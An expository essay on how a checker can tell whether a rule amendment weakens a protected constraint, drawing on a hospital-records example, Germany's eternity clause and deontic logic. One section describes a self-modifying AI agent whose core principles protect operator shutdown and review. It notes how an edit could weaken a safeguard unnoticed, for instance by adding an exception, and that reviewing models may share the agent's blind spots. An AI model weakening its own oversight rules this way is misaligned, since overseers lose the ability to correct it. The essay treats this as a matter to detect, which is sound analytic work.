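# Deciding whether a rule change weakens a protected constraint

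## The question and the terms it needs

Some sets of rules contain a constraint that later amendments may not weaken. Constitutions have such constraints, and so do some computer programs that edit their own instructions. Whoever guards the constraint must decide whether each proposed amendment weakens it. The answer is obvious when an amendment deletes the constraint, but often not when it adds an exception, narrows the constraint's scope or changes what one of its words means. The question belongs to logic and to the theory of norms, which studies what rules require and how they fit together.

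For example, a hospital might have the rule "do not release a record to anyone who is not staff unless the patient has consented". Requests differ by recipient (staff, contractor or outsider), record type (medical or billing) and whether the patient has consented (yes or no), so there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible requests.

| Request | Recipient | Record | Consent | Release under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
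| 1 | staff | medical | yes | allowed |
| 2 | staff | medical | no | allowed |
| 3 | staff | billing | yes | allowed |
| 4 | staff | billing | no | allowed |
| 5 | contractor | medical | yes | allowed |
| 6 | contractor | medical | no | forbidden |
| 7 | contractor | billing | yes | allowed |
| 8 | contractor | billing | no | forbidden |
| 9 | outsider | medical | yes | allowed |
| 10 | outsider | medical | no | forbidden |
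| 11 | outsider | billing | yes | allowed |
| 12 | outsider | billing | no | forbidden |

The rule forbids release on requests 6, 8, 10 and 12. The record type makes no difference yet, but an amendment could make it matter.

### Norms, definitions and protection

A norm is a rule that obliges, forbids or permits something, often under a condition. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, prohibition and permission, usually starts with obligation and defines the rest from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) gives the traditional definitions, in which OB p means "it is obligatory that p" and ¬ means "not". A statement p is impermissible when OB ¬p holds and permissible otherwise. If neither p nor ¬p is obligatory, p is optional. On the traditional view, every statement is exactly one of obligatory, optional or impermissible. Under the hospital's rule, release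 is impermissible on four requests and optional on the other eight.

Under these definitions, anything the rules don't forbid is permitted. If the hospital deletes its rule without replacing it, release becomes permissible on all 12 requests, even though nobody has written a rule permitting it.

Obligation also differs from necessity because people can break obligations, whereas whatever is necessary is true. Watching what clerks do therefore won't show what the rule forbids, and one has to work out which cases would break it. The set of all such cases is the norm's violation set. For the hospital's rule, it consists of releases on requests 6, 8, 10 and 12.

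A norm set consists of the norms in force and the definitions they use. Definitions do not oblige anyone to do anything, but they are needed to apply the norms. For example, "Staff are the people whom the hospital employs directly" establishes that contractors are not staff, and without it nobody could fill in the last column for requests 6 and 8.

A revision replaces one norm set with another. A protected constraint is a norm that revisions may not weaken. The clause that protects it is also a norm, but it is addressed to the people who make amendments. It forbids them to pass certain revisions, much as the hospital's rule forbids clerks to release certain records.

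Article 79 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, is a well-known legal example. In the English translation hosted by the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), its second paragraph requires any amendment to have the support of two thirds of the members of the Bundestag (the parliament) and two thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat (the chamber of the federal states, or Länder). Whatever the majority, the third paragraph declares "inadmissible" any amendment affecting the division of the country into Länder, their participation on principle in legislation, or the principles laid down in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. Germans call this third paragraph the eternity clause. The rest of the text can still be amended, and *Does Germany's Basic Law need an update?* (2026), an explainer on deutschland.de, counts around 70 amendments since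 1949.

As worded, Article 79(3) protects principles rather than specific sentences. Parliament may therefore rephrase Article 20 if the principle survives, but it could violate the clause by adding a paragraph elsewhere. "Affecting" is also broader than "weakening", since an amendment that strengthened the protection of dignity would, read literally, affect it. The Federal Constitutional Court must settle such disputes and can reject an amendment. Article 79(3) does not list itself among the things it protects.

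An AI agent that edits its own rules raises the same problem more often. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent, built on language models, that rewrites its own prompts, tools and program code. Each change is a commit, a recorded edit to the agent's code repository. Before a change takes effect, a panel of language models reviews it against a constitution of numbered principles, which the agent can also see while it works. Principles 0 to 4 form a core that "cannot be deleted or demoted". Principle 0 preserves the operator's power to shut down, roll back or replace the agent. Principle 3 requires review of the agent's changes to itself, and Principle 4 lets the agent rewrite its code and prompts but not the core. The repository of Hope, the longest-running public deployment, received 1,085 self-modification commits in 161 days, nearly seven a day.

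A commit can weaken a principle without deleting or demoting it, for example by adding "except for urgent repairs" to Principle 3. Other safeguards partly protect against this. The software blocks ordinary writes to the constitution, and the agent cannot replace it wholesale. However, the owner can choose a "pro" mode that permits edits to protected files subject to review. The description does not make it quite clear whether this mode covers the constitution. Wherever the mode does apply, the reviewing models must judge whether an edit weakens a safeguard, and Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that such reviewers can share blind spots with the agent.

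### The checker's task

A checker is a procedure that compares two norm sets and reports whether the revision weakens the protected constraint. It may be a court, a committee, a clerk with a table or a program. Its input is the old norm set, with the protected constraint marked, the new norm set, and a description of the cases that can arise, such as the 12 requests. Its output is one of three verdicts:

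- "Not weaker": everything that the constraint ruled out is still ruled out.
- "Weaker": the constraint ruled out at least one case that the new norm set allows. Such a case is a counterexample, and a useful checker hands it over with the verdict, because anyone can then confirm the problem without trusting the checker.
- "Unknown": the checker could not settle the matter with the time and information it had.

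The checker needs the whole new norm set because another norm may forbid what the constraint forbade. Suppose the hospital replaces its protected rule with "release records to staff only". The new rule still forbids requests 6, 8, 10 and 12, along with 5, 7, 9 and 11, so the right verdict is "not weaker". The revision may still be bad, since a patient can no longer have her records sent to an outside doctor, but that is a separate question from whether it weakens the constraint.

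An "unknown" result is not a pass, and the people who run the checker should decide beforehand how to handle it. The cautious choice is to hold the revision back until someone has investigated further. Ouroboros has a similar rule that prevents the system from recording a clean pass if too few reviewers return a result.

### Why comparing the wording fails

The simplest checker would compare the old text of the rule with the new text and flag any difference. It would flag edits that don't weaken the constraint, and it would miss any weakening that leaves the rule's text unchanged.

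Suppose the hospital replaces its rule with "release a record only if the recipient is staff or the patient has consented". Both the old and new rules forbid release exactly when the recipient is not staff and the patient has not consented, although almost all the wording has changed. The violation set is still 6, 8, 10 and 12, so the alarm is false.

Suppose the hospital leaves the rule unchanged but edits the definition of "staff" to include people who work for the hospital under contract. Requests 6 and 8 become allowed, and the violation set shrinks from four requests to two. Comparing the old and new text of the rule would not detect this change. Comparing the definitions as well would catch it, but would also flag every harmless edit to a definition, so the first problem would recur there.

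Article 79(1) of Germany's Basic Law allows amendment only by a law that expressly changes or supplements the constitution's text, so parliament cannot amend it silently through an ordinary statute. The same paragraph makes an exception for certain treaties, including peace settlements and treaties for the country's defence. For these, parliament need only add language clarifying that the Basic Law does not preclude the treaty. The wording of the provisions that might have conflicted with the treaty stays the same. Whether the clarification weakens those provisions depends on what they prohibited before, which cannot be determined by comparing the texts.

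In Ouroboros, the agent can switch to a different underlying model while the wording of its rules stays the same. Razzhigaev and colleagues warn that this may alter what the agent refuses to do without any change in the visible task interface, so they treat the choice of model as a change that needs auditing.

Text comparison is useful for guaranteeing that the text entering the repository is the text the reviewers saw, but it cannot show what that text does. Ouroboros uses it this way, computing a fingerprint of each proposed edit before and after review and aborting the commit if the two differ.

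### Soundness, completeness and decidability

A checker is sound if it never passes a weakening, and complete if it passes every revision that is not a weakening. The checker that compares only the rule's text is neither, since it passes the new definition of "staff" and stops the harmless rewording.

Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A checker that answers "unknown" to everything is sound, and one that answers "not weaker" to everything is complete. It is hard to achieve both, or to secure one while giving up as little as possible of the other. Soundness usually matters more for a protected constraint, because an unsound checker lets records out, while an incomplete one delays or blocks a legitimate amendment. Still, people are tempted to bypass a checker that refuses too many changes.

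The share of revisions that a checker blocks is poor evidence of either property. Hope's reviewers recently blocked 63.5% of revisions, which shows that the review was not a formality. But a panel could block that many and still pass the one that weakened the constraint. Measuring soundness requires knowing independently which revisions weakened the constraint.

A sound and complete checker is easy to build for the hospital. It goes through the 12 requests and looks for one that the old rule forbade and the new norm set allows. The same method works in principle whenever there are finitely many cases and the checker can evaluate the rules on each one. The question is then decidable, meaning that some algorithm answers it correctly, in finite time, for every input.

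But Gödel, Turing and Church showed in the 1930s that some mathematical problems have no such algorithm, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* recounts. Comparing rules that refer to arbitrary numbers or unlimited stretches of time can be a problem of this kind. For such comparisons, any checker that always stops must sometimes return "unknown" or a wrong answer.

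### What a comparison costs

A finite list can still be too long to go through. A request with 30 yes-or-no features instead of three simple ones has 2³⁰ possible forms, over a billion. Complexity theory sorts decidable problems by the time or memory that the best algorithm needs as the input grows. By convention, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains, the measure is the worst input of each size. Let n be the length of the input, in this case roughly the length of the two norm sets written out. Six classes cover most of the comparisons between rules:

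- P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. Theorists treat membership of P as the mark of a feasible problem.
- NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. "Does this revision weaken the constraint?" is in NP when the norms are plain combinations of yes-or-no features, because a counterexample is quick to check even if it is slow to find.
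- coNP is the mirror image: every "no" has a short proof. "Is this revision harmless?" is in coNP for the same simple norms, since a single counterexample proves that it is not.
- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXPTIME allows a number of steps equal to 2 raised to a polynomial in n.
- 2EXPTIME allows 2 raised to the power of 2 raised to a polynomial in n.

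These bounds are far apart. For n = 10, n² is 100, 2ⁿ is 1,024, and 2 to the power 2ⁿ has 309 digits.

P lies inside NP and coNP, which both lie inside PSPACE. PSPACE lies inside EXPTIME, which lies inside 2EXPTIME. Theorists have proved that P is smaller than EXPTIME, but only conjecture that it is smaller than NP. If that conjecture is true, no polynomial-time algorithm finds counterexamples for every pair of norm sets, even when the norms are only combinations of yes-or-no features.

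The word "complete" has a second use in this field, unrelated to complete checkers. A PSPACE-complete problem belongs to PSPACE and is at least as hard as every other problem in it, and the other classes have complete problems in the same sense. Such a label describes how hard the worst inputs are, so the rules that a real hospital writes may be far easier to compare.

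## What it means for one rule set to be weaker than another

The hospital's checker compares the requests for which the old rule forbade release with those for which the new rules forbid it. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2018) defines the same comparison for any system whose possible behaviour can be described. The paper was written for multi-agent systems, in which independent programs or vehicles share an environment and a supervisor adjusts the rules while the system is running. It is preliminary and contains no experiments, but its definitions suit a hospital or a parliament just as well.

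### Violation sets

The definitions start from a model M of what can happen. M specifies a set of states, including a starting state, the possible steps between states, and which statements are true in each state. A path is a sequence of possible steps from the starting state. In the hospital, a path could be one of the 12 requests arriving and the clerk then releasing the record or refusing, which gives 24 paths.

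Viol(M, n) is the set of paths through M that violate the norm n. For a norm set N = {n₁, ..., nₖ}, a path counts as a violation if it breaks at least one of the norms:

Viol(M, N) = Viol(M, n₁) ∪ ... ∪ Viol(M, nₖ)

Now let a revision replace N with N′. Dell'Anna and colleagues call it a relaxation if Viol(M, N′) is a proper subset of Viol(M, N), so that the new norms rule out less than before and nothing new. If Viol(M, N′) is a proper superset, the revision is a strengthening. They call every other revision a "regular alteration". Here are three familiar revisions of the hospital's rule, which forbade release on requests 6, 8, 10 and 12, and a new one:

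| New rule | Forbids release on | Type of revision | Weakens the old rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same text, but contractors count as staff | 10, 12 | relaxation | yes |
| Release to staff only | 5 to 12 | strengthening | no |
| Release only if the recipient is staff or the patient has consented | 6, 8, 10, 12 | regular alteration | no |
| No medical records without consent, and none to outsiders at all; billing records free to everyone | 2, 6, 9, 10 | regular alteration | yes |

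"Regular alteration" therefore covers both a harmless rewording and a change that permits half of what the old rule forbade. The difference may not matter to a supervisor tuning traffic rules, but anyone guarding a constraint has to tell the two apart, and some software does. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, an announcement from Amazon's cloud-computing business, lists four possible results of comparing access policies: equivalent, more permissive, less permissive and incomparable.

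### Which cases can happen

The verdict depends on M as well as on the norms. In one example from Dell'Anna and colleagues, a norm requires vehicles on a certain road to stay below 50 km/h, and its replacement requires them to be scooters. The replacement is stronger, though the two norms share almost no wording, because the example assumes that scooters cannot go faster than 50 km/h. Every vehicle that obeys the new norm therefore obeys the old one too.

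The result changes if M also contains a scooter that can do 70 km/h. A path on which the scooter races down the road violates the old norm but complies with the new one, so it is a counterexample. The new norm still rules out slow cars, which the old one allowed, so the two norms are now incomparable.

Suppose an amendment to the hospital's rule lets contractors have billing records without the patient's consent. If contractors have no means of requesting billing records, M contains no path for request 8. The rule's violation set is then 6, 10 and 12 both before and after the amendment, so the right verdict is "not weaker". Later the hospital opens a website where contractors can request billing records, and request 8 can now occur. The old rule would have forbidden it and the amended rule allows it, so the amended rule is now weaker, even though nobody has changed the rules since the check.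 A verdict of "not weaker" holds only for the M the checker used, and somebody should repeat the check when M changes.

It is safer to put too much into M than too little. If every case the constraint forbade is still forbidden in a large model, the same is true in any smaller model whose paths all come from the large one. An oversized M can therefore cause false alarms, such as a warning about scooters faster than any that exist, but it cannot make the checker miss a weakening. If M omits real possibilities, the checker can miss one. People could then get a weakening passed without arguing about the rule, by persuading the checker's operators that certain cases never arise.

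Enforcement creates a less obvious version of this problem. Dell'Anna and colleagues distinguish sanctioning, which penalises a violation, from regimentation, which makes it impossible. If the hospital's software refuses to send a record on requests 6, 8, 10 and 12, the rule is regimented, and the release paths for those requests are closed. A checker that built M from what the software currently permits would find an empty violation set for the old rule. The empty set is a subset of every set, so any revision would pass, including one that deleted the rule and switched off the block. M must therefore include everything that could happen without the block.

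Existing tools handle M in different ways. AWS's Cedar tool compares policies against a schema, a file that sets out the kinds of users, actions and resources in the application. According to AWS's *Checks for validating policies*, the custom checks in another of its services use only the information in the policies themselves, and cannot determine whether an account belongs to a particular organisation.

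### The whole set or the protected part

Suppose the hospital also has an unprotected rule against giving medical records to contractors. Together, this rule and the protected one forbid release on requests 5, 6, 8, 10 and 12. The hospital then drops the unprotected rule, which allows release on request 5. This relaxes the norm set by the definition above but leaves the protected constraint intact.

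Two different tests are in play here. The whole-set test compares everything the old norms forbade with everything the new norms forbid:

Viol(M, N) ⊆ Viol(M, N′)

The protected-part test starts from the protected constraint c alone:

Viol(M, c) ⊆ Viol(M, N′)

Dropping the ordinary rule fails the whole-set test because of request 5, but it passes the protected-part test because the new norm set still forbids release on requests 6, 8, 10 and 12.

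Any revision that passes the whole-set test also passes the protected-part test, because c is one of the norms in N. But using the whole-set test to guard c would give every other norm the same protection. No revision could permit anything that the old norms ruled out, so a foolish prohibition, once adopted, would be permanent. The protected-part test protects c and leaves the other norms open to revision, just as Germany's eternity clause protects certain principles and leaves the rest of the Basic Law open to amendment.

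The whole-set test is still useful because it shows reviewers everything that a revision newly allows, some of which may matter even though nobody has protected it. AWS's service offers checks close to both tests. One check looks for any access that a reference policy did not grant, and another looks for access to actions or resources that the customer has listed.

On the left side of the protected-part test, c keeps the definitions that were in force before the revision, because otherwise a redefinition would change the standard along with the rule. The right side is the entire new norm set, so a revision may delete the protected constraint itself as long as the remaining norms imply it.

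For example, the hospital might have two further rules, one against release to contractors without consent and one against release to outsiders without consent. The contractor rule forbids release on 6 and 8, and the outsider rule on 10 and 12. Neither implies the protected rule, but together they do, so the hospital can delete the protected rule without weakening the rule set. Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues describe the same pattern at an airport in *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (2017). One norm obliges all passengers to fill in a form, another obliges locals to do so, and a third obliges visitors. They count a norm set as redundant if it contains the general norm alongside either of the narrower ones.

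Removing redundant rules is normal. *Analysing Sanity of Requirements for Avionics Systems (Preliminary Version)* (2015), on requirements for aircraft electronics, includes freedom from redundancy in its definition of a "sane" set. When a constraint is protected, though, a seemingly redundant rule can be worth keeping, because it may be redundant only in M and may cover cases that nobody thought to include there. Suppose the hospital takes on volunteers who are not staff, contractors or outsiders. The deleted rule would have covered them because it applied to anyone who was not staff, but the two remaining rules do not.

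Because norms can overlap, relaxing them one by one can also leave the whole set exactly as strict as it was, though it can never make the set stricter. This calls for a small correction to Dell'Anna and colleagues, who state that if all the revised norms are relaxed, the resulting set is relaxed as well. Suppose the hospital has all three rules and limits the protected one to medical records. That rule now forbids only 6 and 10, but the other two still cover 8 and 12, so the violation set of the whole is the same as before.

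### Revisions that give with one hand and take with the other

A hospital might well propose the last revision in the table in good faith, since it could argue that medical records are more sensitive than bills. The new rule forbids releasing medical records to anyone, including staff, without the patient's consent, which covers requests 2, 6 and 10. It also forbids releasing them to outsiders even with consent, which adds request 9. It allows the release of billing records to anyone.

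| Request | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2: staff, medical, no consent | allowed | forbidden |
| 6: contractor, medical, no consent | forbidden | forbidden |
| 8: contractor, billing, no consent | forbidden | allowed |
| 9: outsider, medical, consent | allowed | forbidden |
| 10: outsider, medical, no consent | forbidden | forbidden |
| 12: outsider, billing, no consent | forbidden | allowed |

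Both rules allow release on the other six requests. Each rule forbids four requests, so a checker that compared only the number forbidden would report no change. But the new rule lets an outsider get a patient's bills without her consent, which the old rule prevented. Requests 8 and 12 are both counterexamples, and either is enough for the verdict "weaker".

A rule change can weaken the constraint even if it greatly increases the number of forbidden requests. For example, a rule that forbade release on every request except 12 would weaken it, despite having 11 violations instead of four. Once a checker has found that a policy is weaker, counting can help describe how much weaker, but it can't replace comparing the sets themselves.

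Patients might still be better off with the proposal, because a leaked diagnosis can do much more harm than a leaked bill. But judging that requires weighting the different requests, and people disagree about the weights. Under a clause that forbids weakening, anyone who wants to make this trade has to change the protection openly and argue for the change. It would be easier for the hospital to keep the old rule and add the new restrictions. The combined set forbids requests 2, 6, 8, 9, 10 and 12, so it passes.

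### Rules that nobody can obey

A contradictory norm set passes the protected-part test whatever it contains. Suppose the hospital deletes its release rule and adopts two others, "keep a copy of every request" and "keep no copies of requests". Let each path now also record whether the clerk keeps a copy, which doubles the number of paths to 48. Every path breaks one of the two new rules, so the violation set contains all 48, including every release that the old rule forbade. The new rules therefore pass the test, although neither concerns the release of records. Because the clerk will break a rule whatever she does, she has no reason left to refuse request 6.

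A checker that derives obligations from one another, instead of going through cases, can fall into the same trap. Parent and van der Torre (2017), in *Detachment in Normative Systems*, discuss it under the name "deontic explosion". It needs only two rules of inference, both of which look reasonable. One of them allows the step from "A is obligatory" to "A or B is obligatory". The other combines two obligations into one, but only when it is possible to fulfil both. Applied to the hospital, the derivation runs as follows:

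1. It is obligatory to keep a copy. Therefore it is obligatory to keep a copy or refuse the request.
2. It is obligatory not to keep a copy. Doing this and also fulfilling the obligation from step 1 is possible, by keeping no copy and refusing. Therefore it is obligatory to keep no copy and refuse.
3. Therefore it is obligatory to refuse.

The same steps would prove an obligation to release the record, or an unrelated obligation such as painting the ward green. Restricting the combination rule to jointly possible obligations was meant to keep contradictions from spreading, but it doesn't prevent that here.

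So the checker needs a second test, for satisfiability, which requires M to contain at least one path that violates none of the new norms. This catches the rules about copies, but it is still too lenient. Suppose the hospital keeps its protected rule and adds "give contractors every record they ask for". On requests 6 and 8, the clerk now breaks one rule if she releases the record and another if she refuses. The norm set is still satisfiable because she can comply on the other ten requests, and the protected-part test passes because release on 6 and 8 is still a violation. But the protection has lost much of its force in the cases it was written for.

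A better version of the test checks whether the clerk has a response that breaks no rule in each situation the clerk can face. Requests 6 and 8 fail this test because every response to them breaks at least one rule. The hospital could repair the revision with a priority rule, such as "in a conflict, the protected rule prevails". The checker would then have to work out the new violation set with that priority applied.

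A rule set can forbid a great deal without contradicting itself. A hospital can obey "Release nothing to anyone" by refusing every request, and the rule does not weaken the constraint. It would bring the hospital to a halt, which is a good reason for a tool to issue a warning, as AWS's Cedar tool does when a policy set denies all requests of a certain type. The verdict should still be "not weaker", because the warning is about usefulness.

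### Lower penalties

Dell'Anna and colleagues also describe reducing a norm's sanction, which leaves the violation set unchanged. In their example, a norm forbids cars to exceed 15 km/h on a 10 km road and sets a €10,000 fine for violations. The system's designer wants no car to spend more than 35 minutes on the road, but the trip takes 40 minutes at 15 km/h, so drivers who obey the norm defeat its purpose. The designer could relax the norm by raising the limit to 20 km/h, which shortens the trip to 30 minutes. Alternatively, the designer could keep the limit and cut the fine to €5, so that more drivers ignore the limit.

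Raising the speed limit and cutting the fine both get cars off the road sooner, but only raising the limit changes what the norm forbids. Driving at 18 km/h violates the norm whether the fine is €10,000 or €5. Under the definition, cutting the fine is therefore a regular alteration, in the same class as a harmless rewording. Dell'Anna and colleagues recognize that this classification is awkward, and write that changing sanctions "goes beyond relaxation or strengthening".

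Changing only the penalty can greatly change how many people have a reason to break a rule. *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2019) defines a norm as a pair (p, s), where p is what should be the case and s is the penalty for failing to bring it about. Whether a driver violates the norm depends on p alone, while s determines which drivers have a reason to. In one example, 60% of drivers would pay up to 2 units to break the norm, 30% would pay up to 3, and 10% would pay nothing. Nobody has a reason to break it if the fine is 4, but 90% do if the fine is 1. These shares are upper limits on how often violations occur, since heavy traffic may stop drivers from speeding even when they want to.

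Under the definition used so far, cutting a penalty does not count as a weakening, because it leaves the violation set unchanged. There are reasons to keep that definition. What a rule forbids is a separate question from how well people obey it, and predicting obedience requires facts about people's preferences that a checker will rarely have. Penalties can also be hard to rank. Dell'Anna and colleagues assume that any two penalties can be compared, as sums of money can, but it isn't obvious whether a month's suspension is more or less severe than a €2,000 fine. Still, a constraint that anyone can break for €5 gives little protection, and an unchanged violation set would probably not satisfy the people who wrote the protecting clause.

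Some drafters specify in the text that failing to enforce a protection can count as weakening it. Article 387 of the Trade and Cooperation Agreement between the European Union and the United Kingdom prohibits either side from weakening its labour protections below an agreed baseline in a way that affects trade or investment between them, "including by failing to effectively enforce its law and standards".

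The violation-set approach can capture the same idea if the penalty becomes a separate norm that tells enforcement officials to "collect at least €10,000 from every driver who exceeds 15 km/h". M then has to include the officials' actions. A path on which a driver speeds and an official collects €5 violates this norm. After the cut, the same path no longer violates it, so the path is a counterexample and the cut counts as a weakening under the protected-part test. This works only if the norm for officials is itself protected, so a drafter who wants penalties to hold should protect both that norm and the one for drivers.

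## Comparing sets of obligations in deontic logic

A checker can try to derive the old obligations from the new ones instead of listing every violation. This helps when there are too many cases to check one at a time, but it requires a logic that determines which obligations follow from which.

### Ideal worlds and Ross's paradox

Standard deontic logic (SDL) is the best-known logic of this kind. It counts some possible worlds (complete ways things could be) as ideal. A statement is obligatory if it is true in every ideal world, as Follesdal (1971) explains in an introduction to the field. SDL also assumes that at least one world is ideal. A statement and its negation therefore cannot both be obligatory, because they are never both true in the same world.

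If p is true in every ideal world, so is "p or q", for any q. OB p therefore entails OB (p or q). In the 1940s the Danish philosopher Alf Ross pointed out that this sounds odd. "You ought to post the letter" would entail "you ought to post the letter or burn it", and someone who heard only the second sentence might burn the letter and believe she had done her duty.

Ross's objection is a good one if somebody offers the derived sentence as advice, but it doesn't count against using entailment to measure strength. "Post the letter" rules out both burning the letter and leaving it in a drawer, while "post it or burn it" rules out only leaving it in a drawer. Suppose the hospital replaces "refuse the request" with "refuse the request or tell the patient afterwards". The old rule entails the new one by Ross's step, but the new one doesn't entail the old one, because a release followed by a phone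 call to the patient satisfies only the new rule. The revision therefore weakens the rule. A logic that blocked Ross's step to give better advice would make the two rules look incomparable.

### Rules for what to do after a violation

SDL does worse with contrary-to-duty norms, which prescribe what to do once somebody has broken another norm. The standard example comes from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, who published it in 1963. Farjami and Pasetto (2026), in *Constrained Input/Output Logic in HOL*, use a version with four sentences:

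1. Jones ought to help his neighbours.
2. If he helps them, he ought to tell them he is coming.
3. If he doesn't help them, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He doesn't help them.

The sentences seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. Let h stand for "Jones helps" and t for "Jones tells them". SDL has no special conditional for norms, so a drafter has to use the ordinary "if ... then" of logic (→) and place it either inside the obligation or outside. Every arrangement goes wrong somewhere:

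- If sentence 2 is OB (h → t) and sentence 3 is ¬h → OB ¬t, the result is a contradiction. Sentences 1 and 2 give OB t, while 3 and 4 give OB ¬t. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* derives the same clash from a story about an apology.
- If both conditionals go inside, sentence 3 becomes OB (¬h → ¬t), which already follows from OB h. This is Ross's step again, because "¬h → ¬t" is equivalent to "h or ¬t".
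- If both go outside, sentence 2 becomes h → OB t. That follows from the bare fact that Jones doesn't help, since an ordinary conditional is true whenever its condition is false.

When a logic wrongly derives a norm from the others, a checker based on that logic will approve a revision that deletes it. Suppose the hospital also protects the rule "if a record goes out without the required consent, tell the patient". Let r stand for such a release and n for telling the patient. SDL derives OB (r → n) from OB ¬r, the ban on such releases. A checker that writes the notification rule as OB (r → n) will therefore approve a revision that keeps the ban but deletes the notification rule.

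The violation-set tests pass this revision too. Every release the clerk doesn't tell the patient about already violates the main rule, so the notification rule adds nothing to the violation set. Yet after the revision, a clerk who has sent out a record by mistake no longer has to tell the patient. To detect this loss, a checker must compare what the rules require in each situation, including those the rules forbid.

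### Norms as pairs

Makinson and van der Torre (2000) proposed a family of logics suited to this in *Input/Output Logics*. They write a norm as a pair (a, x), where x is what ought to be the case when condition a holds. In *What is Input/Output Logic?*, Makinson and van der Torre (2007) explain that the pair is not a statement, because people can respect a norm or not, but it makes no sense to call the norm true or false. The hospital's ban on releases without the required consent becomes (⊤, ¬r), where ⊤ is a condition that always holds, and its notification rule becomes (r, n).

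The simplest operation, out1, turns facts into obligations in three steps:

1. Take the known facts A and add everything that follows from them logically.
2. Collect x from every pair (a, x) whose condition is now among the facts.
3. Add everything that follows logically from what step 2 collected.

In symbols, out1(N, A) = Cn(N(Cn(A))), where Cn(A) is the set of all logical consequences of A, and N(B) is the set of all x such that N contains a pair (a, x) with a in B.

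The same operation also has a description in terms of rules that derive new pairs from old ones. Three rules do most of the work in out1:

- Strengthening the input: from (a, x), derive (b, x) if b implies a.
- Weakening the output: from (a, x), derive (a, y) if x implies y.
- Conjunction: from (a, x) and (a, y), derive (a, x and y).

The other operations add one or both of these rules:

- Reasoning by cases: from (a, x) and (b, x), derive (a or b, x).
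- Reuse: from (a, x) and (a and x, y), derive (a, y).

Out2 adds reasoning by cases, out3 adds reuse, and out4 adds both. Suppose the hospital has three norms: log every contractor's request, log every outsider's request, and tell the patient about every logged request. The table shows what the clerk must do, depending on what she knows about the person asking.

| Operation | She knows it is a contractor | She knows only that it is a contractor or an outsider |
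|---|---|---|
| out1 | log | nothing |
| out2 | log | log |
| out3 | log, tell the patient | nothing |
| out4 | log, tell the patient | log, tell the patient |

In the right-hand column, neither "contractor" nor "outsider" follows from what the clerk knows, so only reasoning by cases produces an obligation. Reuse treats an obligatory log entry as if it already existed, so the norm about logged requests applies. Makinson and van der Torre call both of the added rules questionable. The problem with reuse is that if the clerk forgets to log the request, the norm about telling the patient doesn't literally apply, because there is no logged request.

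All four operations detect the deletion of the notification rule. In situation r, the remaining norm (⊤, ¬r) yields ¬r and its consequences, such as "¬r or n", but not n alone. The pair (r, n) is no longer derivable, so the verdict is "weaker".

Makinson and van der Torre also define "throughput" versions, which add the input facts to the output. These versions don't detect the deletion, because in situation r the output would contain both r and ¬r, and everything follows from a contradiction, including n. The throughput versions of out2 and out4 treat each pair (a, x) as the ordinary statement a → x. For rules about single cases, comparing norm sets this way gives the same results as comparing violation sets.

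### One query for each old norm

N′ is at least as strong as N if, in every situation, N′ yields all the obligations that N yields. This holds exactly when every pair in N is derivable from N′, so the checker needs to test only the pairs that the drafters wrote down. Comparing the outputs directly would never finish, because each output contains infinitely many logical consequences.

To see why, let out(N) be the set of all pairs derivable from N under one of the four operations. It has three properties:

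- It contains N.
- Adding norms to N never removes anything from it.
- Deriving again from the derived pairs produces nothing new, so out(out(N)) = out(N).

An operation with these properties is called a closure operation. Suppose every pair in N is derivable from N′. Then N is a subset of out(N′), so everything derivable from N is in out(out(N′)), which equals out(N′). Conversely, if everything derivable from N is also derivable from N′, then N's own pairs are derivable from N′.

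The comparison therefore takes one query for each old norm (a, x) in N, to check whether x is in out(N′, a). If only one norm is protected, one query is enough, however many other norms the hospital has.

As an example, let N contain (a, x) and (x, y), where a means "a contractor asks for a record", x means "the clerk logs the request" and y means "the clerk tells the patient". A drafter merges the two norms into one, so that N′ contains only (a, x and y). This looks like tidying up, but the two queries give different answers:

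1. For (a, x), the situation is a. N′ yields "x and y", which implies x, so the pair is derivable.
2. For (x, y), the situation is x. Since x doesn't imply a, N′ yields only tautologies, and the pair isn't derivable.

The new norm is weaker than the old ones under all four operations, because the old norms require the clerk to tell the patient when she happens to log a staff member's request, and the new one doesn't. No obligation is lost in situation a itself.

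The reverse comparison depends on the operation. Deriving (a, x and y) from N requires reuse, which out3 and out4 allow, so N is strictly stronger than N′ under those operations. Under out1 and out2, N requires only x in situation a, while N′ also requires y, so the two sets are incomparable. If a clerk neglects to log a contractor's request, N′ still requires her to tell the patient, but N does so only if one accepts reuse.

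Whoever protects a constraint should therefore also specify the operation. If nobody has, out1 is the safe choice. The other three operations only add rules to it, so any pair derivable under out1 is also derivable under them, and a revision that passes with out1 passes with the rest.

A check based on out1 flags more changes than one that compares violation sets. When the hospital had separate rules for contractors and outsiders, it could delete its general rule about everyone who isn't staff without changing the violation set. But deriving the general rule from the two narrower ones requires reasoning by cases, which out1 doesn't support, so the out1 check flags the deletion. The flag has some value, because a clerk on the telephone may know only that the caller isn't staff, and under out1 she can't derive an instruction from the two narrower rules.

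### When conflicting norms give way

Reusing outputs as inputs can produce contradictory obligations after a violation. In Chisholm's example, the norms are (⊤, h), (h, t) and (¬h, ¬t), and the situation is ¬h. Out1 yields h and ¬t, which are consistent with each other, though Jones can no longer fulfil h. Out3 also uses h as an input and derives t, as Farjami and Pasetto note, so its output contains both t and ¬t. Every obligation then follows, which is called deontic explosion. A checker using out3 should therefore run one more query for each protected norm (a, x), to confirm that the output of N′ in situation a is consistent.

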